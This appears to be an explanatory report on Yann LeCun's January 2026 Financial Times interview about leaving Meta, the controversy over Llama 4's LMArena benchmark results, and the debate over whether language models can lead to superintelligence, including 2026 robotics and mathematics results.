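# Yann LeCun's January 2026 Financial Times interview on leaving Meta and the limits of language models

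## What did LeCun tell the Financial Times, and what did he forecast?

On 2 January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who was leaving Meta after twelve years. He had been its chief AI scientist and was starting his own company. He said the published test results for Llama 4, Meta's flagship AI model of 2025, "were fudged a little bit." He also called large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots, a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

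The remarks drew attention partly because LeCun helped develop deep neural networks, which include large language models. In the late 1980s he developed convolutional neural networks, a design that let computers recognise images. Bank machines running his system for reading handwritten digits at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks. LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), ran it for five years and then became chief AI scientist.

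### Language models and world models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which training adjusts gradually to improve the outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text. Given the opening of a letter, it assigns a probability to each word that might follow, picks one, adds it to the letter and repeats. Developers now usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and connect it to tools and images.

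LeCun wants to build something else, a world model. He defines the term in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with a Google executive. The model takes the state of the world at time *t* and an action that someone imagines taking, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1:

*next state = f(current state, action)*

A system with such a function can plan by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and choosing the one whose predicted result comes closest to a target. A kitchen robot could work out that sliding a plate to the left would push a glass off the counter, without having to try it.

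His own design for learning such models is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. It predicts an abstract summary of missing data and skips unpredictable details. V-JEPA is the version for video. LeCun calls the larger goal "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. He was already using the name in a talk in Paris while he was at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that he pronounced it like the French word for "friend".

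Goldman (2025) points out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that superintelligence has no agreed definition. The word usually means AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. LeCun does not think it impossible, but he disputes how to get there. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

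### The 2025 reorganisation and his departure

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed. In June, Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. (Reports also put the price of this deal at $14 billion or $15 billion.) Meta got a 49% stake without voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

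On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that he was gathering the company's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Wang would lead it as chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, would run products and applied research. In the memo, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, Zuckerberg also named eleven new researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and announced research on a new generation of models that would reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

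LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. He now reported to Wang, who had founded a successful company but, as Goldman noted at the time, was not a computer scientist. A month later, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, chief scientist of the new group. LeCun would remain chief scientist only of FAIR, according to Wagner (2025) in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*.

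Former employees had told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. On 11 November Smith relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun planned to leave. LeCun confirmed it about a week later in a friendly post. The Star's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* (2025) quotes him saying that he would continue the AMI research programme in a startup, with Meta as a partner.

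### What he said in the interview

The January interview was less friendly. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* gives most of the quotations that other outlets repeated.

LeCun said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare their models. The outline of this was already public. LeCun confirmed it as a senior figure at Meta, but he had not built the model, and he had recently said that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM work since the first Llama. This makes one part of the coverage hard to accept. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, Landymore writes that Zuckerberg pressed "LeCun's unit" to speed up, and attributes the failure of Llama 4 to that pressure. But Llama 4 came from the GenAI organisation, a separate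 product group. In the quotations, LeCun complains that people on the product side could have used "really cool stuff" from research but chose what was "essentially safe and proved". He said that "when you do this, you fall behind".

LeCun said Zuckerberg was very upset about the benchmarks, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and then sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. This is LeCun's interpretation of Zuckerberg's reaction, and the coverage includes no reply from Zuckerberg. But his account fits the order of events, since the new division came less than three months after Llama 4.

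Headlines focused on LeCun calling Wang "young" and "inexperienced". The longer quotation in Ngo (2026), *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*, is more mixed. "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know," LeCun said, before objecting that Wang had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. When the interviewer suggested that younger colleagues had not told LeCun what to do until Wang arrived, he answered, "Alex isn't telling me what to do either." He then added the interview's most repeated line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." There's plenty of pride in that answer, but in context LeCun was denying that Wang gave him orders, not describing a clash over them.

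LeCun did describe a disagreement over the technology. He called the researchers Meta had recruited "completely LLM-pilled", internet slang for being wholly converted to an idea. He supposed that many at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would rather he stopped telling the world that "LLMs basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He refused, citing his integrity as a scientist. He said staying had become "politically difficult", presumably because Meta had just named a division after superintelligence and staffed it with LLM specialists, while he, one of its chief scientists, was saying publicly that LLMs would not get there.

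LeCun later gave WIRED a calmer account of his departure, reported in Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. He said that doing the same thing as the other LLM companies was "not my interest", and that he told Zuckerberg he could do his own work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". Zuckerberg replied that they could work together. The two accounts are compatible, and neither makes Wang's appointment the main cause of his departure.

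The new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs. Its chief executive is Alex LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla. LeCun became executive chairman because he is "too disorganized for this, and also too old" to run a company day to day. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reported before the interview that AMI Labs was seeking €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, with headquarters planned for Paris and no investment from Meta. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion (Oreskovic, 2026).

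### The forecasts

Four of LeCun's statements are about the future and specific enough to check, at least in principle. He didn't say what would count as any of them coming true, so the criteria in the last column below are inferred from what he said. The two timings for AMI Labs come from The Decoder's paraphrase, which quotes only the word "baby".

| Forecast | Wording | Deadline | What would count as success |
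|---|---|---|---|
| More people will leave Meta | "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave" | None | Many further departures after 2 January 2026, especially from the former GenAI organisation |
| LLMs will not lead to superintelligence | "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" | None | Superintelligence comes from a different design, or LLMs stall short of it; an LLM that got there would refute him |
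| AMI Labs will have early systems | "baby" versions ready within a year | About the start of January 2027 | A new, working world model from AMI Labs that predicts the results of actions and plans with them |
| AMI Labs will have full-scale systems | A few years after the "baby" versions | Roughly 2029 or 2030 | Systems that plan, reason and keep a lasting memory in real use, beyond a demonstration |

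The forecast about departures is the safest of the four. More than half of the researchers who wrote the original Llama paper had left Meta within months of its publication, and the 600 job cuts were only ten weeks old, so a few more resignations would prove very little. In The Decoder's account, the remark comes straight after the sidelining of the GenAI organisation, which suggests LeCun meant the people who had worked on Llama. The subheading of Small (2026), *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, presents the remark as a warning that Wang will trigger an exodus. The quoted words do not mention Wang, so LeCun shouldn't get credit or blame for a prediction about him.

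Whether LeCun's dead-end forecast proves right depends on what counts as an LLM. He told Manyika that some systems have an LLM produce many candidate answers and a second network choose the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". If the forecast covered only pure LLMs, he could explain away almost any success, but he has mostly ruled that out himself. On a podcast in December 2025, The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025), he listed the ways laboratories were improving LLMs, including synthetic data, paid human instructors and new forms of reinforcement learning, and said of the whole programme, "It's just never going to work." It seems fair to hold him to that broader version, which covers LLMs as companies train them.

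The forecast is also narrower than much of the coverage implied, because it concerns only superintelligence. Meta could build the best LLM in the world, release it to billions of people and make a fortune without proving LeCun wrong. According to the description of a later podcast, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he called LLMs a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence "despite being useful products". Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) argued that he was missing the point, because Meta needs good LLMs to compete whether or not they lead to superintelligence. That is a reasonable objection to his thinking on strategy, but it doesn't affect the forecast. The Decoder mentions as background that Meta was preparing two models, code-named Mango and Avocado, for the first half of 2026,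 but attributes no prediction about them to LeCun.

LeCun also did not predict that Meta's hiring spree would fail, though he was plainly sceptical of it. The $100 million figure for the largest offers came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was losing staff to Meta. When asked about such offers, LeCun said, "The future will say whether that was a good idea or not."

Of the four promises, only the one about "baby" systems has a date close enough to test, and "baby" is an easy standard to meet. AMI Labs should have to show more than a small model trained on video, because LeCun had already created V-JEPA at Meta. He hedged the longer timetable: "Maybe there is an obstacle we're not seeing yet." He had earlier been more cautious, estimating that world models might need about a decade to mature, as Smith reported two months before the interview.

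## What was wrong with Llama 4's benchmark results?

Meta advertised Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from an unreleased version of the model. The released version did much worse on the same leaderboard. Critics also accused Meta of privately testing many variants and keeping the best, and of training the model on the test questions. There is strong evidence that the advertised score came from an unreleased version, but the evidence for training on test questions amounts to one anonymous post.

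### The score and the model behind it

Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Scout has 109 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time. Meta claimed in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once and that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks.

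In the post, Meta then praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, citing an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) that ranks models by people's votes. The score put Meta in second place. Meta disclosed that the score came from a special version, but used the score to promote the ordinary one. The claim about cost was also doubtful, because developers pay by the length of a model's output and the experimental version wrote longer answers.

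Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on LMArena than it did elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, found the explanation in Meta's own wording. "It is just a different model," he wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, calling the results "fake". But he thought the model released to the public was "quite smart", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality*.

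LMArena responded within days in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and promised to test the released version. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised models. Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions.

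By 12 April, the released Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop from 2nd to 32nd looks worse than it was because many models had nearly equal scores. Some popular Anthropic models ranked below older Qwen models from China. Arena (2026) ranks the released Maverick 260th of 427 on its 22 November 2026 leaderboard, which includes many newer models.

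Maverick did better on some other tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave the released version 49 points, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release. Both Llama 4 models did poorly on long documents. On a story-comprehension test with 120,000 tokens of text, The Decoder reported 90.6% accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.1% for Maverick and 15.6% for Scout, which Meta had advertised as handling 10 million tokens.

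### How a model can be tuned for votes

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank sports players. On the usual scale, if model A has score *R*ₐ and model B has score *R*ᵦ, then

*probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ)/400))*

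Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The method accounts for the strength of opponents, so it can compare two models that have never been matched against each other.

But the votes only record which answer someone preferred. Voters don't have to check whether the code runs or the facts are right, and people also like qualities that have little to do with either, such as length and formatting. The leaderboard's organisers had known this since at least August 2024, when they introduced "style control" (LMSYS, 2024). It adds each answer's length and formatting to the statistical model to estimate how much they contribute to a score. With this adjustment, small models such as GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

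In April 2025, LMArena went on to study tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. They found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about what a 100-point lead on the leaderboard would produce. Cheerful answers may also be longer or better, so this doesn't show that cheerfulness itself adds 100 points. In their full analysis, length mattered far more than anything else they measured, and the number of emojis made almost no difference.

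In the published battles, the experimental Maverick gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emojis. With style control on, it fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. The adjustment shifts every model's score, so the 110-point drop doesn't measure how much style helped Maverick. When Chen and colleagues also controlled for tone and emojis, it again ranked lower than in the ordinary table. Fifth place is still far above the released version's 32nd, so either the controls missed some of what Meta had tuned, or the experimental version was better in ways that voters reasonably cared about.

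A model can improve at winning votes without improving at much else, because training strengthens whatever it rewards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of LMArena, by training versions of a model with different amounts of data from the leaderboard. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test modelled on the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena's organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it does little to support the idea that a gain on one kind of test will carry over to others.

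Tuning a model for conversation is perfectly legitimate if the company then releases that model. The trouble starts when it takes one score from the tuned model and the rest from another. Suppose two models each do well on one test and badly on the other:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Best score from either | 80 | 80 | 80 |

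Every number in the bottom row is a real result, but no single model averages 80. Someone who downloads A or B gets a model that averages 70.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks after the launch, the dispute spread from one model to the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify models that companies were testing anonymously, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site, including the models' replies about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

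Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper. LMArena, which has an opposing interest, disputes much of the paper, but its published reply does not challenge the count of Meta's variants.

Testing many variants and picking the highest score can raise the result even if no variant is better than the others. Every measured score contains some luck, and the highest score tends to be the luckiest. If ten equally good variants each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer will on average score about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, the average excess is about 20 points.

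Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical models' error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by entering many times and keeping the highest score. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10, as in the example above.

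It is harder to say how much testing several variants raises a score in practice. The paper's simulations are not much help, because they show a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, when more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena says the spread of scores in the simulation is arbitrary, and puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone, since more votes mean less random error. LMArena also says the effect fades as new people vote on the model after its release.

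But variants also really differ, and a company can choose the one whose manner voters like best. More votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena sees no harm in it: "Chatbot Arena helps providers identify their best models, and that is a good thing." This is true only if the model that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes, and the experimental Maverick counts against that view.

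The organisers also stressed, in a reply quoted by Willison, that "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison was disappointed that this did not address companies' ability to test dozens of models and quietly drop the ones they don't release. The statement is also hard to reconcile with events that same month, when LMArena published a score for a version of Maverick that Meta had not released.

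Testing 27 private variants gave Meta the opportunity to choose among them, but Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' final scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much the company gained by choosing. The testing was not against the rules. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could test variants privately.

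LMArena has since tightened its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A company that wants a score published shortly before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. This requirement would have caught the experimental Maverick. Companies may still test several private variants.

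### Did Meta train on the test questions?

The most serious accusation has the least evidence. An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a researcher in Meta's GenAI organisation, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the later stages of training. A model trained that way can score well by memorising answers. VentureBeat could not verify the post, and many readers doubted that it was real.

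Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the GenAI organisation, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven results on the companies hosting Llama 4, which had received the models as soon as they were ready and needed several days to get them working properly.

His explanation has some merit, because early scores did change. Artificial Analysis raised Scout from 36 to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A". That was a change in the marking, not a repair by a hosting company, but it shows how far off a first result could be. However, Maverick gained only one point from the same change. Hosting problems also cannot explain the LMArena affair, because the experimental Maverick was a different model by Meta's own description.

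Poor results on outside tests don't prove that Meta trained on test questions either. Maverick solved only 16% of 225 coding tasks in one user's test, which could mean that Meta had inflated its own figures, but also that the model was weak at coding or badly set up. Training on test questions would also be a strange way to raise a model's ranking on LMArena, where visitors write their own prompts. The accusation remains unproven without a named witness or an analysis of the training data.

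### What LeCun's remark adds

LeCun's remark about using different models for different benchmarks supports the charge that Meta presented results from different models as if they came from one. The launch post and LMArena's statement show this for at least one benchmark. His remark also implies that someone chose which model to use for each benchmark, though he did not say how many variants there were or mention private testing. The published quotations do not suggest that Meta trained on test questions, so LeCun and Al-Dahle do not contradict each other.

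It is safer to assume LeCun meant only the case covered by the public evidence, which is one special version on one leaderboard. "Different models for different benchmarks" could describe a practice used across the whole launch table, which would be news. But he offered no further example, and The Decoder took him to be describing what had come out almost immediately after the release.

LeCun was senior enough to hear what had gone wrong with Llama 4's benchmarks, but he did not see it firsthand. Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025) paraphrases a November 2025 post in which he said that he had not worked even on the first Llama, which a small FAIR team in Paris built. His contribution was to push for Meta to release Llama 2 openly. He presumably learned what he knew about Llama 4's benchmarks from colleagues.

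He also had reasons to be hard on the people involved, since his new company was a bet against their kind of model. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he complained in 2026 that Meta had drawn FAIR into short-term work connected with Llama, though he insisted that he was not bitter. But he was admitting something embarrassing about a company he expected to keep as a partner, and the phrase "a little bit" suggests he was not trying to do as much damage as possible. His word alone would not establish the charge, but Meta's launch post and LMArena's statement had already done so nine months earlier.

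## Are language models a dead end for superintelligence?

Nobody has built a superintelligence from any design, so LeCun's forecast is still open. But some of his arguments looked weaker in December 2026 than in January. He had said that LLMs cannot really reason and do not understand the physical world. Since then, AI has proved a famous conjecture in theoretical computer science, and LLMs have begun to control robots, though slowly and unreliably.

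Coverage of the interview includes LeCun's conclusion but very little of his reasoning. Nearly all of the case below comes from talks, articles and other interviews, some from before this interview and some from after.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun said in a July 2025 talk that LLMs could not understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason or plan "to the extent that we'd like" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025).

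The complaint about memory arises because an LLM's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless the software around it saves notes and feeds them back in.

LeCun's objection about reasoning and planning is more technical. An LLM produces each token by running its input through a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation for every token. If it must answer yes or no straight away, it can't spend longer on a hard question than on an easy one. People can, and LeCun thinks they do it by imagining different scenarios, which a world model would let a machine do.

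The obvious reply is that an LLM can write out its reasoning before it answers. A thousand tokens of reasoning give it roughly a thousand times the computation of a one-token answer. LeCun doesn't deny this, but in an interview in *AI for the Real World* with Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, he called the technique "a very, very inefficient way" of getting such systems to approach reasoning. He may well be right that it is inefficient, but an inefficient method can still work, especially when companies are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

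LeCun also objected to Manyika that developers improve LLMs by paying experts to write example answers, but can never afford to cover every question. On unfamiliar questions, he said, a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's favourite argument compares the text that trains an LLM with what a four-year-old has seen. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on a recent interview, gives the figures. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second:

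*text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes*

*vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 115 trillion bytes*

LeCun rounds both to 100 trillion. He told Gamble that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text, and concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic shows that vision supplies a huge amount of data quickly, but not that LLMs have too little data, because the two totals are about equal. LeCun adds that visual data contains things about the world that text leaves out. That is plausible, but bytes are a poor measure of that information. By this method, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in about 7 billion bytes, as many as several thousand books contain. Children born blind also grow up intelligent without visual data, although LeCun can fairly answer that they learn about the world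 through touch and hearing.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train their leading models on images too. LeCun needs his next argument to rule those models out.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

An LLM chooses its next token from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give each one a probability. There are far too many possible video frames to list this way. Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number more than 3,000 digits long. LeCun told Manyika that a probability distribution over all possible video frames is "mathematically intractable".

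Most of the detail is also unpredictable. LeCun's example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on the direction, when only the fall is useful to predict. LeCun told Gamble that he had worked on the problem for more than 15 years and spent the first ten "essentially failing" because he was trying to predict pixels. He uses JEPA to avoid predicting them.

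This is the best of his arguments, and it comes from hard experience, but it isn't a proof. The number of possible books is also astronomically large, and LLMs handle this by predicting one token at a time. Developers can do the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and treating them as tokens. LeCun's answer is "Frankly, it doesn't work that well", which is a judgement about results so far and could change.

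An LLM can also take a camera image as input and respond with words or code, without predicting any images. LeCun's argument about generating video doesn't rule this out, and LLMs came to control robots this way in 2026.

### Do small errors ruin long answers?

An older argument of LeCun's concerns errors. Suppose each step of an answer fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the answer. Then

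*probability that an n-step answer is right = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being right, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which credits this argument to LeCun and others in 2023, disputes the assumption that every token carries the same risk. It argues that most tokens are nearly certain given the context, and only a few involve a real decision. If only ten of the 100 tokens carry the 1% risk and the rest carry none, the chance of a right answer rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

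Models can also go back and correct their mistakes. A model that corrects nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.001, which again gives about a 90% chance of a correct answer over 100 steps. That chance still falls as answers get longer, but much more slowly.

Some evidence also supports LeCun's side. Errors that depend on each other can make matters worse, because a mistake stays in the text and the model builds on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with an error rate that grows at every step, but doesn't fit it to data. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), LLMs reliably fix errors when told that someone else made them, but miss the same errors in their own output. But just adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%.

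The formula therefore describes a real danger for long answers, but it doesn't set a limit on them. The danger matters least where a computer can check the result. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of ten will be correct, and the checker can pick it out.

### Semafor, Hassabis and Wilson

Semafor thought the question hardly mattered to Meta, but it accepted LeCun's view that scaling up LLMs won't produce superintelligence, calling it "more or less consensus". That consensus is doubtful, since Semafor cites no survey and some of the best-known people in the field had been arguing with LeCun about the path to human-level AI only weeks earlier.

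One of them was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, though their dispute dates from December 2025, before the interview. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, compared with a cheap computer. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he thinks brains and today's large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

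Much of this dispute is about what a word means, and neither side's position settles whether language models can lead to superintelligence. LeCun has no doubt that machines will surpass people, whatever anyone calls the result. Hassabis's claim about what is possible "in theory" also leaves open whether an LLM could learn enough with the data and computers that companies can afford. The DeepMind researcher Adam Brown had earlier disagreed with LeCun more directly, arguing that predicting the next token at a massive scale produces something people recognise as understanding.

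In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, went further and claimed that ordinary AGI (artificial general intelligence) had already arrived. LeCun replied that no robot can do a job without being trained for it. He added that no company has a level 5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere a person can, yet a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He made the same argument in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

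That is a good answer to Wilson, because a machine with ordinary human abilities ought to be able to learn to drive. It is weaker as an argument against LLMs in particular, because the systems engineers have spent many years designing for self-driving cars have not reached level 5 either.

### The test from mathematics

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is fairly quick to compute. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus, but the proofs show that no method can compute it with a number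 of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

This is very hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that LLMs can't reason. No expert could have supplied the answer in training, because none had it. A long proof is also the kind of chain that should fail according to the error formula.

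LeCun had already made an exception to his case against LLMs in the July 2025 talk, where he called mathematics, and perhaps coding, "a special case" because people do that kind of thinking on paper. He later told Gamble that LLMs work so well in these two fields because "the mere manipulation of symbols" is the substance of the reasoning. For everyday common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there."

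The exception is reasonable but big, because coding and mathematics are a large part of AI research. If LLMs become good enough at both, they could help invent the next design. It would then be odd to call them a dead end, even if LeCun is right that the final system won't be an LLM.

### The test from robots

Robots are a fairer test because LeCun chose them. In July 2026 he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and briefly leading a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. Earlier LLMs had mostly given high-level instructions for other software to carry out,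 but Astra could specify the gripper's exact positions.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), LLMs controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

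All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Simulations can overstate a robot's ability, but tests on real robots show similarly mixed results. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks LLMs first and second in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every specialised design. But on the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, the best LLM finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about half an hour and $115 in tokens.

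"Completely useless" was therefore wrong, or at least out of date within months. Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, had LeCun in mind when he listed the supposed barriers to LLMs controlling robots, including weak physical and causal understanding. In September, he wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) that the barriers "are starting to melt away".

The results are less damaging to LeCun's deeper claim that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions. A robot that moves a little, looks and corrects itself can finish many tasks without predicting very far ahead. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) describes roughly this pattern in the first Astra, which could correct local errors but struggled with precision, fast-changing situations and using two arms together. A good world model should help most in those areas. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers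 12 benchmarks and 8 real robot set-ups, concludes that the model had largely reached basic competence but not practical usefulness.

Some of the skill may also come from outside the general model. Anthropic found in 2026 that LLMs mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a separate controller that engineers had already trained. Playground suggests that developers may have begun training LLMs specifically for robots, because the newest ones do better than their coding ability would predict. That would fit LeCun's complaint that LLMs need training for each new kind of situation, though the complaint will matter less and less if such training keeps working this well.

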